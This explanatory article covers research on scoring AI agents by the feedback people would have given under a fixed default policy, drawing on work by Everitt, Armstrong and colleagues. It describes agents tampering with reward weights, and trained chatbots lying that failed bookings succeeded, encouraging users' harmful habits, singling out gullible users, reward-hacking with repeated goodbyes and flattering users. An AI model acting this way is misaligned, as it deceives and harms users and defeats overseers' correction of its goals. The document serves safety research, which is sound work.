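# Scoring an AI by the feedback it would have received under a fixed default policy

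## What problem is feedback under a default policy meant to solve?

An AI that learns what to do from human feedback can raise its score by influencing the people who give the feedback. Scoring under a default policy is a family of designs meant to address this problem. The designers fix in advance a non-optimised way of acting, called the default policy, such as doing nothing or walking over to a person and waiting there. They then score the AI by the feedback people would have given if it had followed that policy, regardless of what it actually did.

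The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and picks actions. Its policy gives the probability of each action, given everything the agent has observed so far. An episode is one run of interaction from start to finish, such as a game of chess or a conversation. During an episode the agent receives numerical rewards, and training changes the policy to increase the expected total. A reward function assigns a reward to each state of the world.

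Good reward functions are hard to write. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual cycle, in which a designer writes a simple proxy for what the user wants, the agent finds some easy behaviour that scores well on the proxy but that nobody wanted, and the designer patches the proxy and tries again. Many researchers therefore collect human feedback (ratings, comparisons, demonstrations) and let a program infer the reward function from it, instead of writing the function by hand. The implemented reward function is the rule that computes the agent's reward at a given moment. Researchers hope that feedback will bring it closer and closer to the function the user had in mind.

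### How feedback becomes a target

Engineers usually learn the reward function in one stage and train the agent on it in another. If the first stage ends before the agent takes any action, the agent has no feedback to influence. But if the agent acts while it is learning its reward function, its actions affect what people tell it, which changes the reward function and so how much reward its later actions bring. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as the human's feedback becoming an optimisation target.

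A toy world shows how little this takes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, place an agent on a small grid where it can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

*w*(diamond) × diamonds in the goal area + *w*(rock) × rocks in the goal area,

where each weight is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds only. The weights start out the wrong way round, so that rocks pay and diamonds cost, but if the agent steps on the user's square, the user sets them right. Each weight also has a square of its own, and standing on that square flips it. Suppose the agent can get one diamond and two rocks into the goal. An agent that visits the user and does the job properly earns 1 per step. One that avoids the user and collects rocks earns 2. The best plan of all is to flip the diamond weight to +1, leave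 the rock weight alone and push everything in, for 3 per step. Everitt and colleagues report that a standard agent's optimal behaviour is of this last kind: it makes both weights positive and gathers both sorts of object.

The agent maximises the reward it receives, as its designers asked. But the rule for computing reward and the person who corrects that rule are both part of the world the agent can affect. Feedback tampering means influencing the feedback that trains the reward function so as to receive more reward without doing the intended task. Dodging the user is a mild case. In another hypothetical from Everitt and colleagues, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer designs its own update that always gives it the maximum reward.

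### Reading incentives off a diagram

These researchers draw causal influence diagrams to say exactly when an agent has something to gain by tampering. The diagrams are causal graphs, with variables as nodes and arrows from causes to effects. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A dotted arrow into a square comes from a variable the agent knows when it makes that decision.

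Take a household robot that learns from its owner's comments. The structure comes from Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*; the robot is only there to give it a body. In the morning the robot takes an action, A₁. The action affects the state of the kitchen at noon, S₂. It also affects the owner's comment on the morning's work, D₁, which depends on the owner's preferences, P, as well. A program trains the reward function on the comment, then uses that function to score the kitchen at noon, and the result is the reward R₂. The arrows make two routes from action to reward:

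- A₁ → S₂ → R₂
- A₁ → D₁ → R₂

The robot can earn reward along the upper route by cleaning, or along the lower route by getting the owner to make a comment that will translate into generous scoring, perhaps by flattering them.

In this literature, an instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that raises its reward. Both conditions require a causal path, so influencing X can be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a reward. D₁ lies on such a path, but the preferences P do not, because no arrow runs into them. In this diagram, the robot therefore has nothing to gain by trying to change what its owner wants. This conclusion depends on the diagram being accurate. If a robot's behaviour can change its owner's tastes over the years, the diagram should include an arrow from A₁ to P, and the conclusion no longer follows.

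Much of the later theory relies on a refinement that Everitt and colleagues add in the reward-tampering paper. Suppose the owner's comment isn't used for training, and the robot only reads it before deciding what to do at noon. The comment could then affect reward only through the robot's own later actions. The robot's only reason to influence the comment would be to make it more informative, as one wipes a dirty gauge to get a better reading. It would gain nothing from a false comment, though extracting information from people can be unpleasant too.

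A diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, but it cannot prove that one exists. If there is no path from one variable to another, the second cannot depend on the first. Even when there is a path, the dependence may be absent, because the probabilities of the effect may be the same whatever the cause's value. For example, an agent has no reason to tamper with an implemented reward function that already gives every state the maximum reward, even though the diagram is unchanged. The diagram also doesn't show whether a particular agent is capable enough to exploit a path that does offer a benefit.

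### The envelope

The rule suggests removing every path from the agent's decisions to the feedback that determines its reward. Ending the feedback before the agent starts would do this, but then nobody could correct faults in the reward function that the agent's behaviour later revealed. Correcting such faults was a large part of the reason for keeping a human involved. Armstrong and colleagues explain the alternative with three versions of a thought experiment about an envelope.

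If a new agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour earlier, and it properly obeys, it cannot manipulate its goal. The message was written before the agent's first action, so the agent can find out what was written but cannot change it.

Now suppose the agent is told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in the envelope in an hour's time. The obvious plan is to write the message itself before then and choose a reward that is easy to earn. It could also persuade the writer to choose such a reward, or block the doorway to keep the writer out. All of these plans use the directed path from the agent's action, through the message, to the reward.

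In the remaining version, the agent is scored by the reward that somebody would have written in the envelope in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write whatever it likes in the actual envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because its score depends on what would have been written if it had never acted, and what it writes now is no evidence of that. The default policy in this example is never being switched on.

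Only the middle instruction can be manipulated. The last one is just as safe as the first, but it still lets an hour of further human thought count towards the goal. This combination makes the idea attractive. The drawback is that nobody ever reads the message that would have been there, so somebody or something has to estimate it.

### Do trained systems really steer their feedback?

This problem matters in practice only if real systems learn to influence their own feedback. When Everitt and colleagues wrote about reward tampering in 2021, they thought that agents at the time mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. Their present-day example was a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. The evidence has become stronger since then, mostly from chatbots.

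Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, to please simulated users. Another language model played each user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on those, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process. In about 128,000 opening prompts across four settings, users talked to a chatbot therapist about habits such as gambling or drinking, requested help with bookings, asked whether to try something risky, or asked about politics.

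Within a few rounds the model had learned behaviour that its safety training should have prevented. In the booking setting, the tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. As a therapist, it learned to encourage a user's habit when the user rated encouragement highly.

The model also learned which users to target this way. When the researchers made only 2% of the simulated therapy users gameable, meaning that harmful behaviour could win good ratings from them, the model singled those users out and behaved properly with the rest. The users' background notes described the gameable ones as gullible, but the effect did not depend on that word. With an equal mix of both kinds of user, a favourite colour worked just as well as a cue. When nothing in the opening message distinguished the two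 kinds, the model probed users during the conversation, then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

The obvious remedies did poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training set, barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, although it improved the model's results on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lie, but the model began persuading users not to book instead.

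The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that this behaviour can emerge under a simple training method, but it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour emerges in products. The users were simulated, and the researchers concede that some of the scenarios were unrealistic, including one with a booking tool that never works.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a real user of Meta's chatbot would leave a heart, or Love Reaction, on a message. They then trained a larger Llama model partly on that prediction. They randomly assigned users to three versions, with at least a million prompts for each. The version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, a rise from roughly 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Some of that gain may be genuine, since people may like a warmer chatbot. But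 users tend to leave hearts when they are saying goodbye, and the model learned to say goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not finished. Its helpfulness score dropped by 16%. Han and colleagues call the goodbyes reward hacking, and they are a fairly harmless example of it.

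A more harmful case came from OpenAI in the same spring. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw the update three days after release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this, along with other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because several things changed at once and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment, the episode cannot show how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, much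 as Williams and colleagues found in the laboratory that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues call their result "feedback gaming" rather than feedback tampering, because the model mostly exploits flaws in how people already give ratings, while "tampering" suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the people themselves. The distinction affects how much a default policy helps. A simulated gambler who wants to hear that one more ticket is fine already wanted to hear it before the chatbot wrote anything. Feedback gathered under a default policy would probably reflect the same wish, and a reward function learned from it would still reward encouragement. The default policy does remove the incentive to change people, for example by persuading a hesitant user to try something risky and then getting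 good ratings because the user enjoyed it.

The idea takes two forms. The first, the counterfactual reward function, scores the agent's actual behaviour with the reward function that human feedback would have produced if the agent had followed the default policy. Researchers draw this as a twin network, a single graph that shows the actual and imagined worlds side by side. The second is the counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI that is rewarded only in erased episodes, those in which nobody reads its answer.

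## How does a counterfactual reward function work?

Suppose a household robot has inferred that its owners disapprove of stealing. Nobody has commented on a theft yet, so the robot's reward function doesn't penalise stealing, and taking the neighbour's ladder would help it clear the gutters sooner. Whether the robot takes the ladder depends on which version of its reward function it uses to judge the plan. Everitt and Hutter (2018) compare three versions in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, with stealing as one of their examples.

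A stationary reward function uses only the feedback that people have given so far. The robot takes the ladder and stops stealing only after the owners find out and their complaint changes the reward function. It has no direct incentive to influence future feedback, because it doesn't consider future feedback when it plans. But its goal changes with each new comment, so it may keep abandoning its plans, like a person who books dentist appointments and cancels each one at the last moment. If it also foresaw those changes, it would have a reason to prevent them, for example by incapacitating the people who give the feedback.

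A dynamic reward function also uses the feedback that the plan itself would provoke. The robot now foresees the complaint and leaves the ladder alone. But it can also foresee the praise it would get by deceiving its owners, and that praise counts in favour of deceiving them.

The counterfactual reward function is Everitt and Hutter's compromise. The robot still looks ahead to future feedback, but only the feedback its owners would give if it followed the default policy. It can use what it knows about their views on theft if their comments in that imagined history would reveal those views. As with the imagined envelope, it gains nothing from deceiving them in the actual world.

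### Two copies of the world

Everitt and colleagues draw this design as a twin network, a kind of causal graph that Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl introduced in 1994 for answering "what if" questions.

Begin with the actual world, over three time steps. The world starts in state S₁. The agent takes action A₁, which leads to state S₂, then takes action A₂, which leads to S₃. The implemented reward function changes alongside the states, and its successive versions are Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃ (Θ is the Greek letter theta). Each version depends on the one before it, on the latest state and action, and on the reward function the user really has in mind, written Θ*. In an ordinary agent, S₂ and Θ₂ both have arrows into the reward R₂. The tampering problem comes from one path in this graph:

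A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂

The counterfactual setup adds a second copy of the world, marked with tildes. It starts from the same state S₁, and the user has the same Θ* in mind. In this copy, the default policy picks the actions, which lead to states S̃₂ and S̃₃ and to reward functions Θ̃₂ and Θ̃₃. The designers fixed the default policy in advance, so no arrow runs from the agent's decisions into this copy.

The last step is to rewire the rewards. Cut the arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ and draw one from Θ̃₂ instead, and do the same at every later step. Each reward now takes its state from the actual world and its reward function from the imagined one:

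R₂ = R(S₂; Θ̃₂)

The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

R(S₁; Θ̃₁) + R(S₂; Θ̃₂) + R(S₃; Θ̃₃) + …

In words, the total measures how good the actual outcome is by the standards that people's feedback would have set under the default policy.

The agent can still change Θ₂ by dodging the user or rewriting the code, but Θ₂ no longer affects the reward. The reward instead depends on Θ̃₂, which the agent cannot change. The path A₁ → S₂ → R₂ remains, and the designers want the agent to use this path because it runs through the state of the world.

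Θ̃ scores what happens in the actual world using feedback from an imagined one. The agent may bring about states that the default policy would never have reached, so Θ̃ must score states that received no feedback in the imagined history. It can do this because a reward function assigns a score to every state, but the quality of those scores depends on how well Θ̃ generalises from the imagined feedback.

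### Predict, infer, score

The diagram shows the objective but not how to pursue it. Everitt and colleagues give a three-step procedure, which the agent applies to each policy it considers.

1. Predict. Starting from everything that has happened so far, the agent predicts how the future will go under the candidate policy: the states, the actions, and the successive versions of the actual reward function.
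2. Infer. The agent joins the past and the predicted future into one complete record and infers from it what the user has in mind. It then imagines the history again from the beginning, with that user and the default policy, and works out which reward functions would have resulted.
3. Score. The agent adds up the rewards that these imagined functions assign to the states it predicted in step 1.

The agent then takes the next action of the policy with the highest score.

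Step 2 does most of the work. The inference about the user follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

P(Θ* | record) ∝ P(Θ*) × P(record | Θ*, actions)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". A hypothesis about the user gets more probability the more plausible it was beforehand and the more likely such a user was to produce this record. Actual feedback no longer sets the reward, but it still matters a great deal because it is evidence about the user, whose imagined feedback does set the reward.

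In the pseudocode, the imagined history follows the default policy from the first time step, not just from the present moment. If the default policy took over only now, an agent that flattered its owner yesterday could still benefit today, because the owner's imagined comments would come from someone already flattered.

The record in step 2 includes feedback that hasn't arrived yet, so the planner has to account for what the agent would learn along each possible future. Everitt and colleagues warn against judging every plan by the agent's current best guess about the user. They were discussing a related design, where the agent learns the user's intended reward function directly, but the same reasoning applies here. If the agent used only its current guess, a plan to ask the user and then do as they say would look no better than a plan to guess.

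The program that turns feedback into a reward function also needs protection. An agent that could replace it with one that gives higher rewards might have a reason to do so. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend that the agent compute its reward function with the current learning program, even if that program is later changed.

The published version estimates the score by drawing one possible future, one hypothesis about the user and one imagined series of reward functions, then computing a total. Everitt and colleagues advise averaging over many draws. The published version also loops through every possible policy, which is feasible in a toy world but not in a large one. Everitt and Hutter add that, in principle, the agent has to simulate the imagined feedback and retrain the reward function on it at every time step, although more efficient approximations may exist.

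### Rocks and diamonds again

For example, in the small grid with rocks and diamonds, the weights initially reward rocks instead of diamonds, and a standard agent does best by making both weights positive.

Everitt and colleagues give the counterfactual agent a default policy that walks to the user and stays there. They assume the agent has already explored the grid and learned how the user corrects the weights. The agent can then work out that the user would have set the weights to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks under the default policy. It judges its plans by those weights, so it gathers diamonds.

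Suppose again that one diamond and two rocks are within reach. The two agents then value the same plans quite differently. These are the rewards per step once the objects are in place:

| Plan | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, push in the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, push in both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Flip the diamond weight, push in everything | 3 | −1 |
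| Ignore the user, push in the diamond | −1 | 1 |

The tampering plan earns the standard agent its highest score but lowers the counterfactual agent's score. Tampering still flips the actual weight on rocks, but the counterfactual agent's score doesn't depend on that weight. The rocks count against this agent because the user would have set their weight to −1.

The bottom row is perhaps more surprising. The counterfactual agent doesn't need to visit the user if it already knows what the user would have done. It doesn't follow the default policy either, because a robot that walks to its owner and stands there will never gather a diamond. The default policy sets the standard by which the agent is judged, and the agent is free to find a better way to act.

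The sum scores each time step with the imagined reward function as it would have stood at that step, so the imagined weights stay faulty until the default policy would have reached the user. This flaw hardly matters if the walk takes a step or two, but if it took a thousand steps, the agent could spend most of them earning reward for rocks.

### What the claim rules out

Everitt and colleagues state the safety property as Claim 5 of their reward-tampering paper. Under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a counterfactual agent can have concerning its actual reward function is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. The agent has no reason to make the function give higher rewards, to stop the user from correcting it, or to preserve it as it is.

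The argument is the one about the dirty gauge. In the twin network, the actual reward function Θ₂ can affect reward only through the agent's own later actions:

A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃

The agent can look at its actual reward function before it chooses A₂, and what it sees may help it choose well. The three assumptions ensure that no other path leads from Θ₂ to a reward and that the agent can't use Θ₂ as a clue to anything else.

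The actual reward function has to be private, meaning it doesn't directly affect the state of the world. A salesperson's commission scheme is private if customers can't see it. If the manager pins the scheme to the shop wall, customers will react to it, so the salesperson has a reason to get a more honest-looking scheme posted there, even if the real pay is calculated from a different document. In the diagram, posting the scheme would add an arrow from Θ₂ to a later state, creating a path to reward that bypasses the agent's own actions.

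The reward function also has to be uninformative about how the world will change, meaning that it shouldn't help an agent that knows the current state and its own action predict the next state. For example, a person might like an empty sink and tend to wash up before bed. If the robot learns of this preference from a correction, it also learns that the sink will probably be empty by morning. The robot might then try to provoke corrections to forecast the state of the kitchen, a use of feedback that Claim 5 is supposed to exclude.

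Finally, rewards have to be state-based, meaning that the reward at any moment may depend on the state of the world and on the function the designers chose for scoring it, but not on which reward function is installed. A gardener's pay is state-based if it depends on how the garden looks. If the gardener also gets extra whenever the contract contains a bonus clause, the pay is no longer state-based, and the gardener can earn more by changing the contract. A counterfactual reward function that rewarded the AI for having a certain actual reward function would restore the direct arrow from Θ₂ to R₂.

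If the agent is also uncertain about how its environment works, the facts it doesn't know about the environment must not influence the reward function or be influenced by it, and the two must have no common cause. Everitt and colleagues think these assumptions would be easy to miss without a diagram, and they accept that in many settings the assumptions will hold only in part. The claim doesn't cover how much damage results when the assumptions fail.

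Claim 5 is only about tampering, so even when all the assumptions hold, the counterfactual reward function may not be the one the user wants. If the user would have pressed the wrong button under the default policy, the agent will pursue the wrong goal. Everitt and colleagues argue only that the default policy should have very little influence on the feedback, so the resulting function may be a good indication of what an unmanipulated user wants.

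### Why the agent may still visit the user

Claim 5 has an exception because the agent's score depends on imagined feedback that it cannot see, and anything that helps it estimate that feedback is valuable.

In a variant of the grid, the agent doesn't know whether the user collects diamonds or rocks, and regards the two as equally likely. A diamond collector would set the weights to +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, and a rock collector would do the opposite. If the agent pushes in the diamond without asking, it gets +1 from one kind of user and −1 from the other, for an average of 0. Pushing in both rocks gives −2 or +2, which also averages 0, as does pushing in everything.

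Now suppose the agent visits the user first and watches how the user sets the actual weights. If the user turns out to collect diamonds, the agent pushes in the diamond and scores 1 per step. If the user collects rocks, it pushes in the rocks and scores 2. The average is 1.5, minus whatever reward the agent loses by making the detour. The visit is worthwhile even though the actual weights don't affect the score, because they are evidence of what the same user would choose in the imagined history.

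If the agent tampers by standing on the weight squares until both weights are +1, the actual reward function reflects only that tampering. The tampering doesn't change the agent's score, and the agent loses a useful source of information.

One simple way for the agent to estimate accurately what feedback it would have received is to follow the default policy for a while and see how people respond. In the grid, this means walking over to the user, which the designers also want. Everitt and colleagues expect this kind of incentive to be desirable in many cases, though not all, because it is in effect an incentive to learn the task.

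A related design, which learns the user's intentions directly, also gives the agent an incentive to learn, but about what the user really wants. The counterfactual agent gains from learning what its reward function would have become under the default policy, and the user's real intentions matter to it only as evidence of that. These differ whenever the feedback under the default policy would have been mistaken or incomplete.

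### Where the idea came from

The counterfactual reward function grew out of attempts to make an AI indifferent to some event. In *Utility indifference* (2010), Stuart Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A highly intelligent AI could take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong instead proposed making the AI indifferent to whether the detonator works, so that it would gain nothing by interfering.

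Feedback raises a milder form of the same difficulty. An agent that will acquire new values from people, but still acts on its present ones, has a motive to manipulate which values it acquires. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) shows when this conflict arises for certain kinds of agent and gives an example of an indifferent agent that avoids it.

Armstrong introduced the default policy in 2017, in posts on an online forum. In *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, he called for a learning process whose result depends only on some outside fact that the agent doesn't control. A commenter objected that people's deepest values may not be such a fact, because people may construct them by reflecting over time, which would leave nothing at the start for the agent to discover. Armstrong replied that he was thinking in counterfactual terms, and that a later post would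 replace his earlier proposal, stratified learning. That post, published on 2 June 2017, defined the agent's reward by what the agent would have learned under a default policy.

This partly answers the objection. People in the imagined history have time to reflect, so values they form only by reflecting can still guide the agent. But the result may then depend on how that history goes. Armstrong conceded this in the same exchange, where he distinguished narrow preferences, which come out the same in many imagined situations, from ambitious ones, which depend heavily on the details. For example, someone would dislike a cold house under almost any default policy, but their considered view of what the far future should look like might vary with the policy.

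Later in 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke illustrated the idea in *‘Indifference’ methods for managing agent rewards* with a robot at a concert where only adults may drink. At the door, the robot can give a customer a wristband, refuse one, or ask for identification, and a human rechecks one customer in a hundred. Later the same robot works at the bar, where it earns reward by serving people who have wristbands. If the robot is rewarded only for its work at the door, it gives wristbands to people who look old enough, but if it is rewarded for both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband so that it can sell more drinks.

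Armstrong and O'Rourke replace the question "Does the customer have a wristband?" with "Would the customer have a wristband if the robot always checked identification?" The answer depends only on the customer's age, which the robot can't change. The robot now gives wristbands at the door to the people it believes to be adults, and it serves those same people. As in the grid, the robot never has to follow the default. Checking everybody would be a poor policy because the robot loses reward for bothering customers.

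Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend the default-policy method when a suitable default is available, but not when people want to control the agent through what they actually do. If a manager wants to decide tonight, with a real wristband, who gets a drink, a reward based on imaginary wristbands won't let her do that. For such cases, they offer another indifference method, which ties the drinks reward to the outcome of the random human checks. The robot can't influence those outcomes, and at the door it can't tell which customers the human will check. A counterfactual reward function also takes away some of people's direct control, since the agent may ignore a real correction that nobody would have made under the default policy.

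Tom Everitt took up the idea in his 2018 doctoral thesis, and his June 2018 report with Marcus Hutter uses the name "counterfactual reward function". Everitt and Hutter saw a resemblance to two proposals from 2014. Nick Bostrom suggested that designers could put an AI's goal in a hidden envelope, so that the AI would have to reason about what it would see if it could look inside. Paul Christiano proposed agents that seek the approval a person would give after thinking about an action for a long time, even though in most cases nobody will do the thinking.

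The 2018 report and the reward-tampering paper that superseded it define the function slightly differently. In the report, the agent trains a single reward function on all the imagined feedback and uses it to judge every step. In the later paper, the agent judges each step by the function as it would have been at that step. Under the 2018 definition, an agent in the grid would get no reward for rocks even at the start, however long the default policy took to reach the user.

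## When is a learned reward beyond the agent's influence, and what did the tests show?

Claim 5 covers one design, in which the reward function comes from a twin network. Armstrong and colleagues study reward learning more generally. They define what makes a reward-learning rule uninfluenceable or unriggable, prove what follows from each property, and compare agents with and without these properties in a small simulated world.

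### The two properties

In their model, the agent takes a fixed number of actions and gets an observation after each one. The full record of actions and observations is a history, *h*. The environment, μ, sets the probability of each observation. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, which gives each possible environment a probability. A reward-learning process, ρ, is any rule that takes a complete history and returns a probability for each reward function R:

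P(R | *h*, ρ)

This definition covers some rules that hardly look like learning. An agent that writes a goal on the ground and then reads it back has a reward-learning process by this definition. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a 2020 post that introduced the paper, explains that the definition is so broad because designers need to check that an AI has learned about anything at all before they ask whether it has learned the right thing.

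In the running example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking one parent, whose answer becomes the child's reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1, on the assumption that reward is easier to get in banking. The four possible worlds are named by the mother's answer and then the father's, so in world BD the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor".

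A learning process is uninfluenceable if its result depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each environment its own probabilities over reward functions, so that for every history

P(R | *h*, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | *h*, ξ)

where the sum runs over all environments. The agent's experience enters only through the last factor, which is its belief about where it is. As with the envelope filled an hour earlier, it can only discover the answer. The counterfactual reward function also meets this definition.

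Suppose the child knows that its parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one. Worlds BB and DD then each have probability ½, and η assigns banker to BB and doctor to DD. The child can learn which world it is in by asking either parent.

Unriggable is a weaker property. It requires only that the agent can't push the expected result in any direction. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, so a child who is equally likely to end up with either function expects ½ banker + ½ doctor. Write *e*(*h*) for the average reward function that the process returns after history *h*. The process is unriggable if, from any point *g* the agent might have reached, the sum over complete histories

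Σ P(*h* | *g*, π, ξ) × *e*(*h*)

is the same for every policy π.

The introductory post compares this to the conservation of expected evidence, the principle that nobody can expect evidence they haven't yet seen to move their beliefs in a particular direction. If an agent's goal depends on how a hidden coin has landed, looking at the coin would end the agent's uncertainty, but the odds it expects are even whether or not it looks. If the agent can also turn the coin over, it can make the odds whatever it likes, and the process is riggable.

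Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see this, put the formula for an uninfluenceable process into the sum above. The policy drops out, and each reward function is left with the probability

Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | *g*, ξ)

The step relies on the fact that a Bayesian's current belief equals the average of the beliefs they would hold after each possible observation, weighted by how likely each observation is. This holds for any experiment, so it holds for any policy.

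The reverse doesn't hold. The same rule, "do what the first parent says", can have either property or neither, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

| The child's prior | Expected function after asking the mother | Expected function after asking the father | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree; both careers equally likely | ½ banker + ½ doctor | ½ banker + ½ doctor | Uninfluenceable |
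| All four worlds equally likely | ½ banker + ½ doctor | ½ banker + ½ doctor | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | banker | doctor | Riggable |

In the bottom row the child isn't learning anything. It picks a career by picking a parent.

The middle row is less obvious, and Armstrong and colleagues prove it by contradiction. If the process were uninfluenceable, η would have to assign a reward function to world BD. When the mother says "banker", the child could be in BB or BD, and the process returns the banker function with certainty, so η must assign banker to both worlds. When the father says "doctor", the child could be in DD or BD, and the process returns the doctor function with certainty, so η must assign doctor to both. η can't assign both banker and doctor with certainty to BD, so the process is influenceable. In BD, the child's choice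 of parent decides its career, but the child doesn't know which parent would send it which way, so it can't use the choice to aim for banking.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with treatment effects in a comment on Armstrong's (2020) post, *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. Unriggable is like a drug having no average effect because it helps some patients as much as it harms others. Uninfluenceable is like a drug having no effect on any patient.

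### Throwing a game of chess

Even an agent that can't shift the average may be able to do a lot of damage. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin flip deciding its side. On heads it plays white and gets 1 if white wins, and on tails it plays black and gets 1 if black wins. Before the flip, the agent may take an action that swaps the two reward functions without swapping the sides. It would then play white but be rewarded for a black win, or the other way round.

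The process is unriggable because swapping doesn't change the expected reward function. The agent gets the white-wins function on heads if it doesn't swap and on tails if it does, so the probability is ½ either way. But the agent should always swap, because losing a chess match on purpose is much easier than winning one, and it ends up doing the reverse of what its designers wanted.

Rohin Shah gives a more everyday version in his summary of the paper for the Alignment Newsletter. A student, Sandra, has to learn a project's deadline from her teacher. She could manipulate the teacher into setting early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects. The overall mix of early and late deadlines would stay the same, so the process would be unriggable, but each deadline would now suit Sandra.

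### How close the two properties are

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, one can build an uninfluenceable process, over a suitable set of environments, that predicts the same observations and returns the same average reward function after every history. An agent's expected reward depends only on those two things, so the same behaviour is optimal for both processes.

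*Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, a post from 2021, illustrates this with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child chooses a parent to ask, the ghost possesses that parent and gives its own answer. There are now only two possible worlds, one for each opinion the ghost might hold, and the process is uninfluenceable because the ghost's opinion determines the answer whichever parent the child asks. The child can't tell this story from the original one, because it asks only one parent and each answer has the same probability as before.

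The two stories lead to different results when the child learns something extra. In the original story, the process is unriggable only because BD and DB happen to be equally likely. If the child finds the mother's diary and learns that she is more likely to answer "banker", the two are no longer equally likely, and the child has a reason to ask her rather than the father. In the other story, finding the ghost's diary shifts the child's expectations about both parents together. A process that is unriggable but not uninfluenceable therefore depends on a coincidence that new information will usually upset.

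The paper's own construction needs no ghost, but it does need some odd reward functions. For the child who thinks all four worlds equally likely, it assigns:

- in BB, 1½ × banker − ½ × doctor
- in DD, 1½ × doctor − ½ × banker
- in BD and DB, ½ × banker + ½ × doctor

After the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their functions is exactly the banker function. The averages are also correct for the other answers. But in world BB, the child's supposed true goal now penalizes success as a doctor, although neither parent ever said it should.

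The theorem also applies to the chess agent. Suppose every world contains two independent coin results, one that appears if the agent swaps its reward functions and one that appears if it doesn't. The agent sees only one of them, so nothing it observes can distinguish this world from an ordinary one. Over worlds of this kind, some uninfluenceable process matches the chess agent's, and its optimal policy is still to swap and then lose. According to the introductory post, the converse may require "impossible" environments. Calling a process uninfluenceable is therefore reassuring only if the environments in the model could really exist.

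### Giving up reward for certain

A riggable process can lead to stranger behaviour. Add one detail to the child whose mother will say "banker" and whose father will say "doctor": asking the mother now costs 1 point, whichever career follows. The two reward functions then score the two questions like this:

| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor function | 0 | 1 |

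Asking the father is better according to both reward functions. But the child asks the mother, since it then gets the banker function and scores 9, while asking the father would get it the doctor function and a score of 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, because every outcome of the chosen policy is worse than every outcome of some alternative, according to every reward function the agent might learn.

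They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this if it acts optimally, and that any riggable process can be relabelled so that an optimal agent does. Relabelling replaces the reward functions with others, in a way that preserves averages, and leaves the rest of the process unchanged. The same evidence still leads to the same label, but the label now stands for a different function. The 1-point penalty for asking the mother is one such relabelling.

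The proof builds the bad case directly. If a process is riggable, there is some point at which two actions, call them left and right, lead to different expected reward functions. Relabel the functions so that every one of them pays exactly 1 more after right than after left, and set their levels as follows:

| | After left | After right |
|---|---|---|
| Function the agent expects if it goes left | 1 | 2 |
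| Function the agent expects if it goes right | −1 | 0 |

The agent gets 1 by going left and 0 by going right, so it goes left, although both functions pay more for going right.

The theorem shows that an agent with a riggable learning process could throw reward away. It doesn't show that every such agent will, because the reward functions its designers chose may not trigger this. But nothing in the learning rule prevents it, so the designers would be relying on the particular numbers involved.

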